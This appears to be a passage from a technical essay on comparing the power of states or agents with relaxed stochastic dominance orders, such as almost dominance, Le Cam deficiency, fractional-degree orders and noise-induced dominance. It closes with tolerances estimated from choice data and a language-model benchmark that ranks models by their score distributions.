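With a tolerance of at least 0.1 but less than 0.2, A therefore ranks above B, but B does not rank above A. At 0.2 or more, each ranks above the other, even though the two states offer different lotteries and most agents prefer one of them.

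An absolute tolerance can also hide large relative differences. With 100 outcomes, the veto falls short of the boost by at most 0.019 and the boost falls short of the veto by at most 0.010, so they count as equal under a tolerance of 0.02. Yet an agent with one good outcome is almost three times as likely to get it with the boost as with the veto. Even a passive agent, which gets each outcome with probability 0.01, falls short of the veto by at most about 0.01, which is also within the tolerance.

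### Why small losses add up

If s falls short of s′ by at most 0.01 on every goal, and s′ falls short of s″ by at most 0.01, then s may fall short of s″ by up to 0.02. Shortfalls can add up along a chain, so ranking states by a fixed tolerance is not transitive. For example, in a long one-way corridor leading to a room, with γ = 0.99, each place falls short of the next by at most 0.01. But on a goal that rewards only the room, a robot 69 steps before the end of the corridor can attain only about half as much as a robot at the end.

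The same can happen when someone loses power gradually. Oberman describes a person who asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can no longer work out the route alone. If we compare each month only with the one before, every loss may be within the tolerance. We would measure the total loss if we compared each month with the first.

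Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, solve the corresponding problem for lotteries by allowing losses only in proportion to a gain in some average. We can derive a similar order for states. Let s rank at least as high as s′ if

shortfall of s against s′ ≤ λ × [POWER(s) − POWER(s′)]

for a fixed λ. If this holds for s and s′ and for s′ and s″, adding the two inequalities gives it for s and s″, because the shortfall of s against s″ is at most the sum of the other two. The order is therefore transitive. It also includes every ranking in the strict power order, where the shortfall is zero and POWER is at least as high.

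Under independent uniform utilities, POWER is 0.7425 for C, 0.625 for A and 0.6 for B. C gains 0.1175 over A with a shortfall of 0.01, so it ranks above A for any λ of at least 0.085. A gains 0.025 over B with a shortfall of 0.1, so it ranks above B only if λ is at least 4. B cannot rank above A at any λ because it has less POWER. The order again depends on a prior, though any other measure that never falls as options increase could replace POWER.

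### Le Cam's deficiency

Statisticians relaxed a similar order in this way in the 1960s. *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) gives the example of a physicist who wants to estimate the half-life of carbon-14 and can either count the decays in two hours or measure how long a fixed number of decays takes. Each option is an experiment, a source of data whose distribution depends on an unknown quantity. In Blackwell's order, one experiment is more informative than another if it allows decisions that are at least as good, whatever the unknown quantity is and whatever the losses from mistakes are. Oberman calls the ranking of states by inclusion of their futures a "Blackwell-type dominance order".

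Blackwell's order leaves many experiments unranked. Suppose test X detects every case of a disease but gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy people, while test Y never gives a false alarm but misses 10% of cases. Neither is more informative in Blackwell's sense. Le Cam's deficiency measures how closely we can imitate one experiment by processing the data from the other, possibly at random. For each processing method, we find the largest total variation distance between the imitation and the original over all values of the unknown quantity. The deficiency is the smallest value of this distance that any method can achieve.

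The best way to imitate Y with X is to keep 75% of X's positive results and change the rest to negative. Sick people then test positive with probability 0.75 instead of 0.9, and healthy people with probability 0.15 instead of 0, so the deficiency of X with respect to Y is 0.15. The best way to imitate X with Y is to change 3/11 of Y's negative results to positive, which gives a deficiency of about 0.07.

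Mariucci presents a theorem of Le Cam for losses between 0 and 1. It states that the deficiency is below ε exactly when we can replace every decision rule for one experiment with a rule for the other that adds less than ε to the expected loss. Loss functions correspond to goals, and processed data to futures. *On statistical Calderón problems* (2019) points out that deficiency satisfies the triangle inequality but is not symmetric, and the same is true of worst-case shortfall.

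Mariucci adds that exact values of the deficiency are rare in practice and that upper bounds are easier to find. For states, we can often bound the shortfall from both sides. A general method for imitating the futures of s′ from s gives an upper bound, and any single goal gives a lower bound.

### Additive relaxations of dominance

For lotteries over money, *Tractable Almost Stochastic Dominance* replaces Leshno and Levy's ratio with an absolute tolerance. Ordinary second-order dominance of X over Y requires that the running total T(t) never fall below zero, while the relaxed version lets it fall to −ε. Lizyayev (2010), in *Stochastic Dominance in Portfolio Analysis and Asset Pricing*, proves that the relaxed version is equivalent to each of two other conditions. The first is that X would dominate Y after adding a non-negative amount that averages at most ε. The second is that no one with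 an increasing, concave utility function and a marginal utility of at most 1 loses more than ε in expected utility by choosing X over Y. Linear programming can find a portfolio that meets the relaxed condition.

A 99% chance of a million dollars needs an average top-up of one cent to dominate a guaranteed dollar. The two relaxations differ more when a loss is large. Lizyayev compares a guaranteed million dollars with a gamble that has equal chances of losing a million or winning a billion. The gamble has a violation ratio of only 0.2%, but it needs an average top-up of a million dollars.

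The long-run comparison of stocks and bonds also shows the difference. In one of Lizyayev's examples, a stock loses 20% with probability 0.4 and otherwise gains 25%, while a bond always gains 3%. As the horizon grows from one period to fifty, the stock's violation ratio falls from 0.41 to 0.03, but the top-up it needs for first-order dominance rises from 9 cents to 73 cents per dollar invested. The amounts at stake grow too, but the top-up still rises as a share of the bond's payoff, from about 9% to 17%. The measures move in opposite directions because the ratio lets a large enough gain offset any loss, while the additive version counts only the loss.

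The distance from X to the nearest lottery that dominates Y in the second order gives the same tolerance. Dentcheva and Yi measure this distance by how far probability has to move on average. They prove that one can reach a closest lottery by only raising X's outcomes, so the distance equals the smallest average top-up needed for X to dominate Y.

Scaling utility itself, instead of marginal utility, to run from 0 to 1 matches worst-case shortfall even more closely. By the threshold identity, the largest loss for any increasing utility function is then the largest amount by which X's chance of exceeding a single threshold falls below Y's. This is 0.01 for the million-dollar lottery against the sure dollar, and 0.999 for the earlier trillion-dollar lottery against a sure million. Both numbers stay the same if we count zeros instead of dollars. Müller and Wiesel credit Kamihigashi and Stachurski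 with a measure of this kind, and point out that a fixed cutoff on this measure does not define an order.

### When outcomes resemble each other

Total variation treats any two different outcomes as entirely different. Suppose again that the third outcome in state A has two versions and a coin toss decides between them. Compared with an agent that can choose the version, an agent in state A has a shortfall of 0.25, because it can give a particular version a probability of only 1/4 instead of 1/2. That shortfall seems too large if hardly anyone cares which version occurs.

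We can instead assign a distance of at most 1 to each pair of outcomes, and consider only goals for which the utilities of any two outcomes differ by no more than the distance between them. The minimax proof still works, but total variation is replaced by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the two versions are 0.1 apart and all other pairs are 1 apart, a probability of 1/4 moves a distance of 0.1, and the shortfall drops to 0.025.

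This also limits what an agent can gain when we merely divide a state into similar parts. In Thorstad's Dreamland, if all the ways of counting sheep are within 0.01 of each other, an agent that can use only one of them has a shortfall of at most 0.01 against an agent that can switch between them all. Setting these distances means making a claim about which goals matter, but it doesn't require assigning a probability to each goal.

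### Several resources at once

In other cases, we may know that more of each resource is better but not how people trade one resource against another. Multivariate first-order dominance ranks one distribution over bundles of resources above another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that increases in each resource. Equivalently, the two distributions can be coupled so that the first always gives at least as much of every resource as the second. For state s to rank above s′, each distribution available from s′ must then be dominated by some distribution available from s.

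This condition is very demanding. Müller and Wiesel note that one multivariate normal distribution can dominate another only if the two have the same covariances. Their relaxation uses the coupling with the smallest average total decrease in resources, and finding it is an optimal transport problem. They divide this decrease by the average total increase in the same coupling. The ratio is at most γ (here a tolerance, not the discount rate) exactly when everyone whose marginal utility for each resource always lies between γ and 1 agrees with the ranking. A tolerance of 0.2 therefore covers people who value no unit of any resource more than five times as much as any other unit. Leshno and Levy's ε is the decrease divided by the sum of the decrease and the increase, so in one dimension γ = ε/(1 − ε).

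Müller and Wiesel apply this to sunshine in Rome and in Siegen, a German city, treating each day as 24 hourly amounts. Rome does not dominate outright. An earlier method showed that a tolerance of 0.525 was enough for 2020, but the exact calculation puts the required tolerance at only 0.11 to 0.16 in each year from 2004 to 2024. Anyone who values no unit of sunshine more than about six times as much as another should therefore prefer Rome's distribution in all those years.

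The relaxed ranking also still holds after small errors in the data, while an arbitrarily small change can make exact dominance fail. Suppose the average totals differ by 10 and the smallest sufficient tolerance is 0.2. If an error moves the probability in one distribution by an average distance of 1, that tolerance rises by at most 0.08.

Light (2026), in *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*, independently develops the same transport condition and extends it to weighted resources and to scores that combine several resources. Light also proposes a second relaxation, which limits the weight on each test of dominance, such as the chance of having at least a certain amount of one resource. Exact dominance lets all the weight fall on the single worst test, but Light lets each test's weight vary only between k and K times its reference weight.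 To check the ranking, one gives every test its minimum weight and puts the rest on the worst tests, up to their maximum. This calculates a conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a worst share of cases.

We can use goals as the tests and a base prior as the reference weights. For the veto and the boost, suppose the worst utility is 0, the best is 1 and the middle one is uniform between them. A's lead averages 0.05 over all goals and −0.05 over the third of goals where A does worst. If each goal's weight can range from half to double its reference value, the worst case spreads half the total weight equally over all goals and puts the other half on that third. A's average lead is then exactly zero. This agrees with the almost-dominance result, where A's lead held up to a factor of 4.

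Light tests both relaxations on data from Olist, a Brazilian e-commerce company. One group of sellers had been much more punctual, and its later orders had better averages on all four service measures. First-order dominance still fails because slightly more of this group's orders had slow carrier transit. But the decreases are only 0.02% to 0.08% of the increases, depending on the scores. Under the other relaxation, the ranking reverses only if about 98.5% of the weight can fall on one test of carrier transit.

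### Wealthy but housebound, poor but mobile

Suppose we grade the wealth and mobility of Oberman's two people from 0 to 10. The wealthy person has a wealth of 8 and a mobility of 1, and the mobile person has a wealth of 2 and a mobility of 3. Only the mobile person can achieve a goal that needs a mobility of 3, and only the wealthy person can achieve one that needs a wealth of 8. Each therefore has a worst-case shortfall of 1 relative to the other, so no tolerance below 1 ranks them.

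The result changes if one more unit of either resource never raises the value of a goal by more than 0.1. The wealthy person then falls short by at most 0.2, because they have two fewer units of mobility, and the mobile person by at most 0.6, because they have six fewer units of wealth. A tolerance of 0.2 ranks the wealthy person higher.

In the transport version, moving from the mobile person's position to the wealthy person's means losing 2 units and gaining 6, so the smallest tolerance is 1/3. The wealthy person ranks higher for everyone who values no unit of either resource more than three times as much as another. In the version with weights, each grade of each resource is one test, and all tests have equal reference weights. The wealthy person passes six tests that the mobile person fails, and fails two that the mobile person passes. If each weight can rise or fall by up to half, each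 of those two tests counts at most three times as much as each of the six, so the wealthy person stays at least level.

These rankings depend on how we grade the resources. If we grade mobility from 0 to 40 instead, the wealthy person has 4 and the mobile person has 12, a lead of 8 that exceeds the wealthy person's lead of 6 in wealth. With equal weight on every unit, the mobile person now ranks higher at a tolerance of 3/4. Light's weights can correct for the finer scale, but someone has to decide how much a unit of mobility is worth compared with a unit of wealth.

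## Intermediate orders and added noise

The transport version limits how much more a person can value one unit of a resource than another. This excludes people for whom only the last few units matter, but also people for whom the first few matter far more than the rest, which is a much less strange preference. It is also possible to limit only how much more a person can value later units than earlier ones.

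### Orders between the first and the second

First-order dominance sets no limit on how much marginal utility can rise with the amount, while second-order dominance does not let it rise at all. *Between First- and Second-Order Stochastic Dominance* (Müller, Scarsini and colleagues, 2017) defines a range of orders between these two, on the grounds that most people are averse to most risks but cannot say they would dislike every risk. For example, someone with a target to reach may prefer to gamble.

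In these orders, marginal utility at any amount can be at most c times as high as at any lower amount. Setting c = 1 gives second-order dominance, and the orders approach first-order dominance as c grows without limit. *Further properties of fractional stochastic dominance* (Mao, Wu and Hu, 2022) restates the definition and numbers each order 1 + 1/c, so c = 2 gives order 1.5. In terms of thresholds, a harder goal such as "get more than $3" can have at most c times the weight of an easier one such as "get more than $1".

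One option pays $2 for certain, and the other pays $0 or $3 on a coin toss. The sure payment's chance of exceeding a threshold is higher by 1/2 for thresholds between $0 and $2, and lower by 1/2 for thresholds between $2 and $3. The area in its favour is 1, twice the area of 1/2 against it, so it ranks higher as long as c is at most 2. A person who needs $3 for a ticket and has no other use for money would prefer the coin toss, whatever c is.

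For the general condition, let B(t) be the area in favour of X at thresholds up to t, and A(t) the area against it. X ranks above Y exactly when c × A(t) ≤ B(t) for every t. Mao, Wu and Hu credit this result to Müller, Scarsini and colleagues. To see why it holds, let m(x) be the lowest marginal utility at any amount up to x, for a given utility function. Marginal utility at x then lies between m(x) and c × m(x). In the worst case for X, it equals m(x) where X does better and c × m(x) where X does worse. Since m never rises, it is a mixture of weights that are constant up to some amount t and zero above it, and each of these contributes B(t) − c × A(t). If none of these differences is negative, X is at least as good. If one is negative, someone in the class prefers Y, namely a person whose marginal utility is c where X does worse below t, 1 elsewhere below t, and 0 above t.

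Setting t to the highest amount shows that the condition implies almost dominance with a tolerance of 1/(1 + c). The converse fails because the intermediate orders also require the gains to come at low enough thresholds. The 99% chance of a million dollars does worse than the sure dollar at the lowest thresholds, so no intermediate order ranks it higher. However, these orders are consistent with the preferences of people with logarithmic utility, whom Leshno and Levy's class excludes at every tolerance.

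### Harder and easier goals for states

In the veto-and-boost example, state A gives the agent a 0.2 higher chance of avoiding its worst outcome and a 0.1 lower chance of getting its best than state B does. If we apply the condition to ranks, A is above B when 0.1c ≤ 0.2, which means c is at most 2. Setting c = 2 corresponds to order 1.5, halfway between the first and second orders. This order covers every agent for which the step from the second-best outcome to the best is worth at most twice the step from the worst to the second-best.

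Intermediate orders also have a counterpart to mean-preserving spreads. One can turn the lower-ranked lottery into the higher-ranked one through a series of steps, possibly followed by raising some outcomes. Each step moves some probability up and some other probability, at higher amounts, down, so that the average loss is 1/c of the average gain. The change from B to A is a single such step, which moves a probability of 0.2 from the worst outcome up to the middle one and 0.1 from the best down to the middle one.

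With four outcomes, the veto ranks above the boost only at c = 1, and with five it does not do so at any value of c. We can reverse the condition by limiting how much more an easier goal may count than a harder one. With five outcomes, going from the top rank down, the boost leads by 5 and 2 units and then trails by 1 and 4. It therefore ranks above the veto if no lower step in utility is worth more than 7/5 times as much as any higher step.

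The same orders apply to distributions of attainable value. The office's lowest two values are 0.2 and 0.1 higher than the workshop's, and its highest is 0.2 lower, so the office ranks higher for every f whose slope rises by a factor of at most 1.5. Between 0.1 and 0.9, the slope of Heitzig and Potham's V^ζ rises by a factor of 9^(ζ−1), which stays within this limit for ζ up to about 1.18. The ranking actually changes at a higher ζ, because V^ζ is not the worst-case f.

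### Limits on risk aversion

*Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Huang, Tzeng and Zhao, 2020) takes another approach, limiting how fast marginal utility can rise by setting a negative lower bound on absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′. If the bound is −a, each further dollar can be worth at most e^a times as much as the one before. *Second Degree Stochastic Dominance with Respect to a Function* (Meyer, 1977) compares lotteries for everyone at least as risk-averse as a reference person.

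Such comparisons reduce to ordinary second-order dominance. If the reference person has the utility function k, everyone who is at least as risk-averse has a utility function that is concave in k. We can therefore replace each amount x with k(x) and apply the second-order test. For the bound −a, the reference function is e^(ax). The sure $2 ranks above the coin toss for $0 or $3 if e^(2a) is at least (1 + e^(3a))/2, which holds when marginal utility grows by at most about 62% per dollar.

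With three ranked outcomes, there is only one step from the lower gap to the upper one, so limiting each step to a factor of 2 is the same as limiting the total rise to a factor of 2. With ten outcomes, a limit of 2 on each step would allow the top gap to be 256 times the bottom one.

Mao, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Characterizing Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance by Invariance Laws*, choose between these rules by which changes to the lotteries preserve the ranking. Among a broad family of intermediate rules, only the one with a fixed factor c always keeps its rankings both when we add an independent random amount to the two lotteries and when we multiply them by an independent positive random amount. This helps in comparing power, because the common scale of the goals is often arbitrary.

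### How noise can create dominance

Adding the same independent noise to two lotteries can create dominance and never removes it. In an example from Mao, Wang and Zhao, X pays 1, 2 or 5 with equal probability and Y pays 0, 3 or 4 with equal probability, so neither dominates the other in the first order. If an independent coin toss adds 0 or 2 to each, X pays 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7 with equal probability and Y pays 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, so X dominates Y in the first order.

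Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove that if lotteries X and Y have finite means and E(X) exceeds E(Y), there is some noise Z, independent of both, such that X + Z first-order dominates Y + Z. Adding further independent noise preserves the dominance. No noise can make X strictly dominate if its mean is not higher. They also prove that if two lotteries have equal means and finite but different variances, suitable noise makes the one with the lower variance dominate in the second order.

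The proof writes the lead of X + Z over Y + Z at a threshold s as a weighted sum of the leads of X over Y at every threshold t, where the weight is the density of Z at s − t. If the noise is spread so widely that its density hardly changes over the range where the lotteries differ, the sum is close to the difference in means times that density, which is positive because X has the higher mean. But far from the centre, the density of a normal distribution changes so steeply that nearly all the weight falls on the thresholds closest to s, and X may do worse at those. Pomatto and colleagues therefore give the noise thicker tails by adding a random number of further independent terms, usually none, to a normal variable.

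The sure dollar shows what thicker tails do. The following calculation uses noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative and whose size has an exponential distribution with mean m. Far below zero, each threshold x has a weight proportional to e^(−x/m). The million-dollar lottery is behind by 0.01 at thresholds below $1 and ahead by 0.99 above, so its lead after the noise is proportional to

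−0.01(1 − e^(−1/m)) + 0.99e^(−1/m) = e^(−1/m) − 0.01

The upper limit of a million dollars makes no visible difference. The lead is positive at this threshold and all others if m is more than 1/ln 100, or about 21.7 cents, so noise with an average size of 22 cents is enough to make the lottery dominate.

A few cents of noise can settle a disagreement about preferences. Consider people with the utility function −e^(−tx), who prefer the sure dollar if t is above ln 100, or about 4.6. Independent noise multiplies the expected utility of both options by the same number. For normal noise this number is always finite, so the noise never changes their preference, however large it is. But exponential noise of 22 cents makes the number infinite for everyone with t above about 4.5. Their expected utility is then minus infinity whichever option they choose, so they no longer prefer the dollar. The theorem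 depends on noise of this kind whenever the lottery with the higher mean has the lower minimum payoff.

The necessary noise is sometimes larger. To compare a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10 with not playing, Pomatto and colleagues construct noise with a standard deviation of $3,525. They consider this realistic for people who face risks to their jobs or house prices. Exponential noise needs an average size of only about $61 for the same bet.

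### Background uncertainty in decision theory

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) uses the same effect to propose stochastic dominance as a general theory of rational choice. Maximising expected value seems right in ordinary cases, but it requires us to give up a large, certain good for a minuscule chance of an astronomical one, and it fails for gambles with infinite or undefined expectations. Standard axioms for expected utility avoid the first problem only by allowing any attitude to risk, so they do not require us to save ten lives with probability 1/2 rather than one life for certain, even if only lives matter.

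Tarsney argues that people who care about the total value in the world are deeply uncertain about how much value exists independently of their choices. This background uncertainty acts as noise. With enough noise, the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominates, but much more is needed when the higher expected value depends on a tiny chance of an extreme payoff.

Exponential noise illustrates the difference. Suppose one option gives v for certain, and the other gives a very large prize with probability p and otherwise nothing. By the same calculation as for the sure dollar, the gamble dominates once the average size of the noise exceeds v/ln(1/(1 − p)), which is close to v/p when p is small. The chance of ten lives dominates the one certain life if the noise averages 1.5 lives. If the chance were 10⁻³⁰, the noise would have to average about 10³⁰ lives, however large the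 prize.

Whether an agent must accept a long shot thus depends on how uncertain it is about the background. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* emphasises that under extreme uncertainty about how much moral value there is, the gamble becomes better "across the board". An agent with uncertainty on the scale of 10³⁰ lives would have to accept it.

*Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) objects to making dominance the whole theory. If neither of two options dominates, the theory provides no way to determine which is more rational, which the essay calls absurd. It keeps dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Tarsney acknowledges that it seems implausible at first that uncertainty about the background could change what someone is rationally required to do, but defends this conclusion.

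### When noise is a fair model for power

To compare states, suppose the total value of a goal is its attainable value plus noise that does not depend on the state or the goal. Neither A nor B dominated the other in distribution under the prior split equally between goals with one good outcome and goals with one bad outcome. If we add exponential noise with an average size just above 1/2, A dominates B.

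A has the higher average, and by the theorem some noise will always make the state with the higher average dominate. Pomatto and colleagues show that a single source of noise can do this for any finite list of lotteries with different means. Large noise therefore ranks states by POWER, so the ranking again depends on the prior. For example, suppose the prior is uniform except for the weight on the goal that rewards only the dead end. With enough noise, the kitchen dominates the dead end if that weight is below 1/7, and the ranking reverses if it is higher.

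Noise also leaves the strict power order unchanged. For any single goal, it adds the same average amount to both states, so an agent that maximises expected value still prefers the state with the higher attainable value. However, noise can remove disagreement about how to combine values across goals, by making all increasing functions f give the same ranking.

Even this requires that much of what counts toward a goal varies independently of the state chosen. That is a reasonable assumption for someone who wants as many people as possible to be healthy, since most people's health does not depend on what that person does, but not for the robot in the building, whose reward comes entirely from the places it visits.

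Goals with values between 0 and 1 raise a further problem because they rule out unbounded noise. Under the prior with two kinds of goals, bounded noise cannot make A first-order dominate B, since A's lowest value is below B's and remains so after the noise is added. Mao, Wang and Zhao show more generally that bounded noise never creates first-order dominance between unranked lotteries whose distribution functions cross only once.

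Finally, an agent with more power may control more of the background. If the agent can influence everyone's health in one state but not in another, the rest of the world is not the same independent noise in both. The model therefore fits small differences in power better than large ones.

### Complete rankings by acceptance and rejection

Another way to rank more pairs of gambles is to compare when people would reject each one, rather than which one they prefer. In *Comparing Risks by Acceptance and Rejection*, Hart (2011) considers gambles with a positive average and some chance of loss. A risk-averse person accepts a gamble if taking it gives higher expected utility than keeping their current wealth. One gamble ranks above another by acceptance if everyone who rejects the first, at any level of wealth, also rejects the second at that level. This order extends second-order dominance but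 is still partial.

Hart obtains complete orders by counting only uniform rejections. In utility-uniform dominance, g ranks above h if, at every wealth level where everyone rejects g, everyone also rejects h. In wealth-uniform dominance, g ranks above h if every person who rejects g at all wealth levels also rejects h at all wealth levels.

Both orders are complete because each compares gambles by a single number. Everyone in Hart's class is at least as risk-averse as someone with logarithmic utility, so the whole class rejects a gamble exactly when that person does. The highest wealth at which that person rejects the gamble is the Foster–Hart measure of riskiness. The wealth-uniform order depends instead on the level of constant absolute risk aversion at which a person is indifferent to the gamble, and the inverse of this level is the Aumann–Serrano index.

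The two orders can disagree. Hart uses the following gambles to show that acceptance alone leaves some pairs unranked, and we can calculate both measures for them.

| Gamble | Foster–Hart measure | Aumann–Serrano index |
|---|---|---|
| g: win $20 or lose $10, with equal chances | 20.0 | 20.8 |
| h: win $50 with probability 2/3, otherwise lose $20 | 22.1 | 19.1 |

At a wealth of $21, everyone in the class rejects h, but someone with logarithmic utility accepts g. But a person with constant absolute risk aversion of 0.05 rejects g and accepts h at every wealth level that covers the possible loss. So g is less risky by the first measure, and h is less risky by the second.

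Completeness also depends on conditions that rule out erratic attitudes to risk. People must accept more gambles as they become richer, but fewer when the gambles grow in proportion to their wealth. Everyone must also reject each gamble at some wealth level. Without such conditions, the uniform tests rank no more pairs than acceptance does.

*On measuring welfare 'behind a veil of ignorance'* (2012) adapts Hart's approach to rank income distributions. We can derive a version for states by replacing wealth with the risk of failure. As we saw, if failure leads to its worst outcome, an agent in the passive state accepts any risk below 1/3 to reach A, whatever its goal. To reach B, an agent with utilities 1, u and 0 accepts any risk below 1 − 5(1 + u)/(3(3 + u)). This threshold falls from 4/9 when only one outcome is good (u = 0) to 1/6 when only one is bad (u = 1).

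| State | Every agent accepts risks below | Every agent rejects risks from |
|---|---|---|
| A (veto) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B (boost) | 1/6 | 4/9 |

Each column gives a complete ranking of states that never contradicts the strict power order, but the first ranks A above B and the second ranks B above A. Both rankings also depend on the passive state as the starting point and on what happens after a failure, just as Hart's orders depend on current wealth.

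Tarsney's result that no complete ranking predicts choice under every symmetric prior applies to both rankings. The first column gives the wrong prediction if nearly all agents have one good outcome, and the second if nearly all have one bad outcome. Hart's orders do not predict choices between gambles either. They always rank a gamble above the same gamble with doubled stakes, but someone with logarithmic utility and $1,000 would prefer g with doubled stakes to g itself.

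## Choosing a tolerance and estimating it from sampled goals

Someone must choose a tolerance ε before almost dominance can rank two options. For lotteries over money, people's choices can suggest an ε, because each choice limits how evenly that person can value different dollars.

### Tolerances from people's choices

Suppose car theft insurance without a deductible costs $20 more than insurance with a $100 deductible, and the chance of theft is 1%. The policy with the deductible leaves the owner $20 better off with probability 0.99 and $80 worse off with probability 0.01. The area in its favour is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 and the area against it is 0.01 × 80 = 0.8, so its violation ratio is about 3.9%. Someone who buys the policy without a deductible must value their most valuable dollar at least about 25 times as much as their least valuable one. A tolerance of 3.9% or more excludes this person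 from the group that must agree.

*Estimating the Critical Parameter in Almost Stochastic Dominance from Insurance Deductibles* (Huang, Kan and colleagues, 2021) uses 939,690 real choices of this kind to find upper bounds on the acceptable violation ratio. *Do Cryptocurrency Hedge Funds Outperform Stocks and Bonds for Most Investors?* (Chen and Huang, 2022) reports that Levy, Leshno and Leibovitch inferred a tolerance of 5.9% in 2010 from the lottery choices of 400 laboratory subjects. The last column of the table gives the largest ratio of marginal utilities that each tolerance allows, 1/ε − 1.

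| Source of the estimate | Tolerance ε | Largest allowed ratio of marginal utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choices of 400 subjects | 0.059 | 16 |
| Low deductibles, 95% of policyholders | 0.0732 | 13 |
| Low deductibles, 99% of policyholders | 0.0405 | 24 |
| Low deductibles, all policyholders | 0.0014 | 713 |

These numbers make the claim that almost dominance matches the preferences of "most" people somewhat more precise. But the allowed ratio depends heavily on the last 1% of policyholders, rising from 24 to 713 when they are included. The insurance estimates also assume that everyone chose optimally, so a policyholder who overestimates the chance of theft will look like someone who values dollars very unevenly.

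Guo and colleagues describe another way to use such data, adapted from the 2010 experiment. The method is to find the largest violation that each member of a group accepts, then check whether the actual violation is smaller than all of these. The resulting tolerance is specific to that group.

Researchers also apply tolerances estimated from one group to another. Chen and Huang use the insurance estimates of 4.05% and 7.32% as cutoffs for 99% and 95% of investors, and conclude that most risk-averse investors would prefer cryptocurrency hedge funds to the S&P 500 index over horizons from nine months to five years. But a cutoff that suits one range of amounts may not suit a wider one. With a tolerance of 5.9%, the group that has to agree includes someone with logarithmic utility only if their highest possible wealth is at most 16 times their lowest. This condition is easy to meet when choosing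 a deductible, but hard to meet in the earlier choice between a sure million dollars and a 0.1% chance of a trillion, where the gamble passes even the strictest cutoff in the table.

### Why these tolerances do not carry over to goals

For states, the tolerance limits how wrong the prior over goals can be, by the theorem that links ε to reweighted priors. How unevenly people value dollars is irrelevant to this limit. People's choices between lotteries reveal something about their utility functions, but we have no comparable data on which goals are extreme for an agent or how common such goals are. If an agent's choices did reveal its goal, we could compare its attainable values for that goal and would not need a prior.

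Useful data would have to come from many agents of the relevant kind. Suppose we could observe the goals of 100 such agents, and 5 of them wanted only one particular outcome. A 95% confidence interval for the share of such agents runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, so their odds relative to all other agents could be 2.4 times higher or 3.2 times lower than in the sample. A factor of 3.2, which corresponds to a tolerance of 0.24, would cover this error if the rest of the prior were right. But about 3% of all agents of this kind could still have a goal that none of the 100 had, and a factor can't correct for that because multiplying a share of zero by any factor still gives zero.

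We rarely have even this much evidence, so any fixed cutoff for states is hard to defend. We can instead estimate the violation ratio and let readers decide whether the prior could be off by more than the factor that ratio allows.

### Estimating the ratio for lotteries

The obvious estimate is the plug-in ratio. One replaces the true distribution functions with those of the samples and computes the areas as before. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* writes the ratio in a convenient form:

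ε = ½ × (1 − difference in means / total area between the curves)

The error in the estimated ratio shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, but it follows its theoretical distribution closely only in very large samples. The paper therefore uses the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original data with replacement, recomputes the ratio for each, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. For example, if 95% of the recomputed ratios lie below 0.05, the data support almost dominance at a tolerance of 0.05.

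Exact dominance does not allow a test of this kind. If one lottery dominates another, there is usually a pair arbitrarily close to them in which neither dominates, and no finite sample can distinguish the two cases. Most tests therefore assume dominance and look for evidence against it, so failing to find any in a small sample proves little. With a positive tolerance, a test can instead assume that almost dominance fails, and rejecting that assumption is evidence for the ranking. The test by Guo and colleagues still assumes almost dominance at a chosen tolerance and rejects it if the violations are too large. They also consider a simpler test that counts the amounts at which one curve is significantly higher, but acknowledge that this doesn't match a definition based on areas.

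*Tests for almost stochastic dominance* checks its method on 500 simulated pairs of samples in each of four settings. In two settings, the curves cross where there are many observations, and the test wrongly found almost dominance in about 5% of cases or fewer, as intended, at every sample size from 1,000 to 50,000. In a third, the curves cross far into the right tail, so the violation depends on a few rare, large outcomes. The test needed larger samples there before its error rate came close to 5%.

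In the fourth setting, two curves coincide over an interval. Sampling noise makes the estimated curves differ there, and the ordinary bootstrap fails. A modified version that treats very small differences separately performed well.

A small estimated violation ratio doesn't rule out a much larger true one, as wage data from Spain show. In a sample of 6,100 women and 9,249 men in their twenties who work full-time, men's hourly wages almost dominate women's. The reported areas imply a violation ratio of about 0.0007, but the upper 95% limit is 0.047. Among all workers, with more than 200,000 observations, the estimate is zero and the upper limit is 0.000004.

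Song and Sun construct bootstrap confidence intervals for the ratio, including versions for comparing inequality and social welfare. They apply these methods to the growth of inequality in the United Kingdom, where one family of welfare comparisons gives small ratios and narrow intervals.

### Relaxed dominance as a benchmark for language models

The risk-aware benchmark by Nitsure and colleagues, which compares language models by their distributions of scores, also needed a tolerance. They compared twelve models on instruction following, using 5,000 test items and eight automatic metrics, and five models on the toxicity of their text, using about 20,000 prompts and six metrics. They tried tolerances of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4, but noted that it is hard to find one that ranks many models consistently.

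Their alternative needs no threshold. For each model, they average its violation ratios against all the others, and the model with the lowest average ranks first. They again use the bootstrap to measure the uncertainty, with a stricter significance level to account for the number of pairs.

On instruction following, the second-order version of this ranking agreed fairly well with a ranking by ChatGPT's scores (rank correlation between 0.7 and 0.75). It also changed less with the number of test items than the usual win rate did. On toxicity, first- and second-order dominance gave the same rankings.

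| Model | Generated text only | Prompt and generated text |
|---|---|---|
| MPT 30B | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 4 |
| Falcon 40B | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 | 5 |

These models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method raises two points that matter for states. The first is that without a threshold, the order of two models can depend on a third. Suppose one model scores 1 on half of the items and 0.25 on the rest, while a second always scores 0.6. By the first-order ratio that Nitsure and colleagues use, the first model has a ratio of 0.43 over the second, and the second has 0.57 over the first, so the first ranks higher. If we add a third model that always scores 0.5, the first model's ratio over it is 0.20 and the second model's is 0. The averages are then 0.32 and 0.28, and the second model moves ahead. The same could happen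 to two states when we add a third to the comparison.

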